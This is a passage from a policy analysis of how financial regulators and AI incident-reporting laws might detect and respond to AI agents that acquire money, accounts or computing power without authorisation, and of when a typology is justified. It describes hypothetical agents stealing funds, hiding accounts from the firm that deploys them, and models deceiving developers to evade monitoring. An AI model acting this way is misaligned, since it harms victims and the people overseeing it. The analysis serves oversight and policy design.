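Something like the laboratory theft has already happened with nearly worthless tokens, so it is a reasonable guess for the first incident involving real money. But it is among the least likely of the five to give an FIU anything it could publish. Those who want to wait for a first case may therefore find that it doesn't lead to a typology.

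### Incident reports that go to other authorities

AI developers have some duties to report serious incidents, but these reports go to bodies other than FIUs. The three laws below apply mainly to companies that build the most capable models.

| Law | Who receives the report | Usual deadline | When a financial loss alone could count |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | More than $1 billion, from certain kinds of conduct |
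| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | A similar threshold |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay | "Serious harm to property", with no fixed sum |

The thresholds matter at least as much as the recipients. Damage from the retailer's agent would fall far below California's billion-dollar threshold, as would the hypothetical loss of $300 million. SB 53 also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases the risk of catastrophe. An agent that hid an account from the retailer would not qualify, because the retailer is not the developer. The EU's wording might cover smaller losses, but regulators would have to decide what counts as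 serious. The EU Act's separate duty for "high-risk" systems would seldom apply, because software that buys advertising is not on the list of high-risk uses.

SB 53 offers a way around the problem of intent. The conduct it lists as capable of leading to a catastrophe includes acts by a model, without meaningful human oversight, that would be theft if a human had committed them. An official can apply this test without deciding what the AI system intended or finding a guilty person. FinCEN could use similar wording to tell banks what to report, without California's threshold, which exists to identify catastrophes.

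California's emergency office may pass incident reports to the federal government, including FinCEN, but it has no duty to do so and must first consider trade secrets and security. From 2027 it must also publish anonymised annual summaries, which will probably be too general to derive red flags from. New York's arrangement is closer to what banks need because the Department of Financial Services supervises state-chartered banks and licenses cryptocurrency firms. Its staff could ask a licensed exchange whether it had seen transactions linked to an incident. In the EU, SARs go to national FIUs, and no standing channel between the FIUs and the AI Office is publicly known.

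Banks also have difficulty sending information to developers. A bank cannot tell a developer that it has filed a SAR, although it can ask the developer about the payments. Section 314(b) protects sharing only between financial institutions, and an AI developer usually isn't one.

FinCEN could bring the two sides together at a FinCEN Exchange, a meeting where officials and invited companies discuss a threat. FinCEN's *Press Releases* lists one on scam centres in the weeks after the October alert, and an Exchange on ransomware in 2020 included technology firms. Such a meeting could work well after a known incident, but it would be a slow way to match thousands of developers' logs with bank records.

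Even reports sent to the right place can reach analysts late. In November 2026 an intruder gained access to some of FinCEN's systems, and the agency took several offline and extended deadlines for affected filers, according to CyberScoop's *FinCEN investigates cybersecurity incident, takes systems offline*. A SAR from those weeks about an AI agent might not have reached an analyst by early December.

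### A rule agreed in advance

An authority could decide now what evidence would lead it to issue a typology. It would have to define what counts as a case. For example, it could require that an agent acquired money, an account or computing power, that records show nobody authorised this, and that at least one financial institution can identify its own part in the acquisition. Somebody other than the developer should confirm the facts, and the financial intelligence unit (FIU) could do this by comparing the institution's records with the developer's logs.

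The rule would then connect the number of confirmed cases to a response. The figures here are only illustrations:

- One case leads to a private notice, which describes what happened and what the institution saw.
- Three cases, involving different agent products, lead to a national alert with provisional indicators.
- Cases in three countries lead their FIUs to propose a FATF project.
- At each stage the authority has 60 days to act or to publish its reasons for not acting.

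Agreeing on such figures would require people who favour waiting to say what they are waiting for, and would give people who want action now a commitment they could hold the authority to. The alerts of 2026 suggest that a White House priority could override that commitment in either direction, but outsiders could still compare what the authority did with what it had promised.

The main objection is that one odd incident is a poor basis for a typology. APG uses the term for arrangements that people carry out in a similar way, and one event cannot show a similarity. If the first agent used a florist's account and rented servers in Ireland, an analyst could not know whether either detail would matter next time. Student aid fraud shows how quickly details change. Fraud rings used to send several students' refunds to one account, but the more sophisticated ones now pay brokers to open a separate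 account for each applicant. An indicator drawn only from the older method would miss the newer one.

If a sign appears in a share q of all cases of misaligned accumulation, and the cases are independent, the chance that n cases all show the sign is q^n. That chance is at least one in twenty only if q is at least 0.05^(1/n), a lower bound that rises with each additional case that shows the sign.

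| Confirmed cases, all showing the sign | Lowest share of all cases that might show it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5 per cent |
| 3 | 37 per cent |
| 5 | 55 per cent |
| 10 | 74 per cent |

A sign seen in the first case might appear in only one case in twenty. Three cases give much stronger evidence, but a sign seen in all three could still be missing from most cases, so the example rule would call the indicators provisional. An authority that insisted on ten cases would have much better indicators but might wait many years for them. The calculation also assumes that confirmed cases are a fair sample. If banks find agents only because of a particular sign, every confirmed case will show it.

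The other doubtful assumption is that incidents are independent. Three thefts by the same product in the same week may have a single cause, so the second and third add little to what the first revealed. This is the reason for counting different products, though it might be safer to count different underlying models, because many products run on the same few models.

The objection is weaker against a notice that contains no indicators. After one confirmed case, an FIU could describe the event, name the agent product and ask institutions to check whether they had seen it. That would help banks find other instances of the same fault without suggesting that all misaligned agents behave alike. FinCEN already issues narrow warnings, and its index lists a January 2026 alert about fraud rings that exploited child nutrition programmes in one state, Minnesota. Investigators had spent years on fraud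 in those programmes by then, so the alert is a precedent for warning about a narrow subject, but not for acting on a single event.

A rule that counts cases also works poorly for a large, public loss. If an agent diverted $300 million in a week, that would count as one case and lead only to a private notice, even though thousands of firms already knew about it. The rule would need an exception for large losses, with the threshold set in advance, because the victims and the developer would be unlikely to agree afterward on what counts as large.
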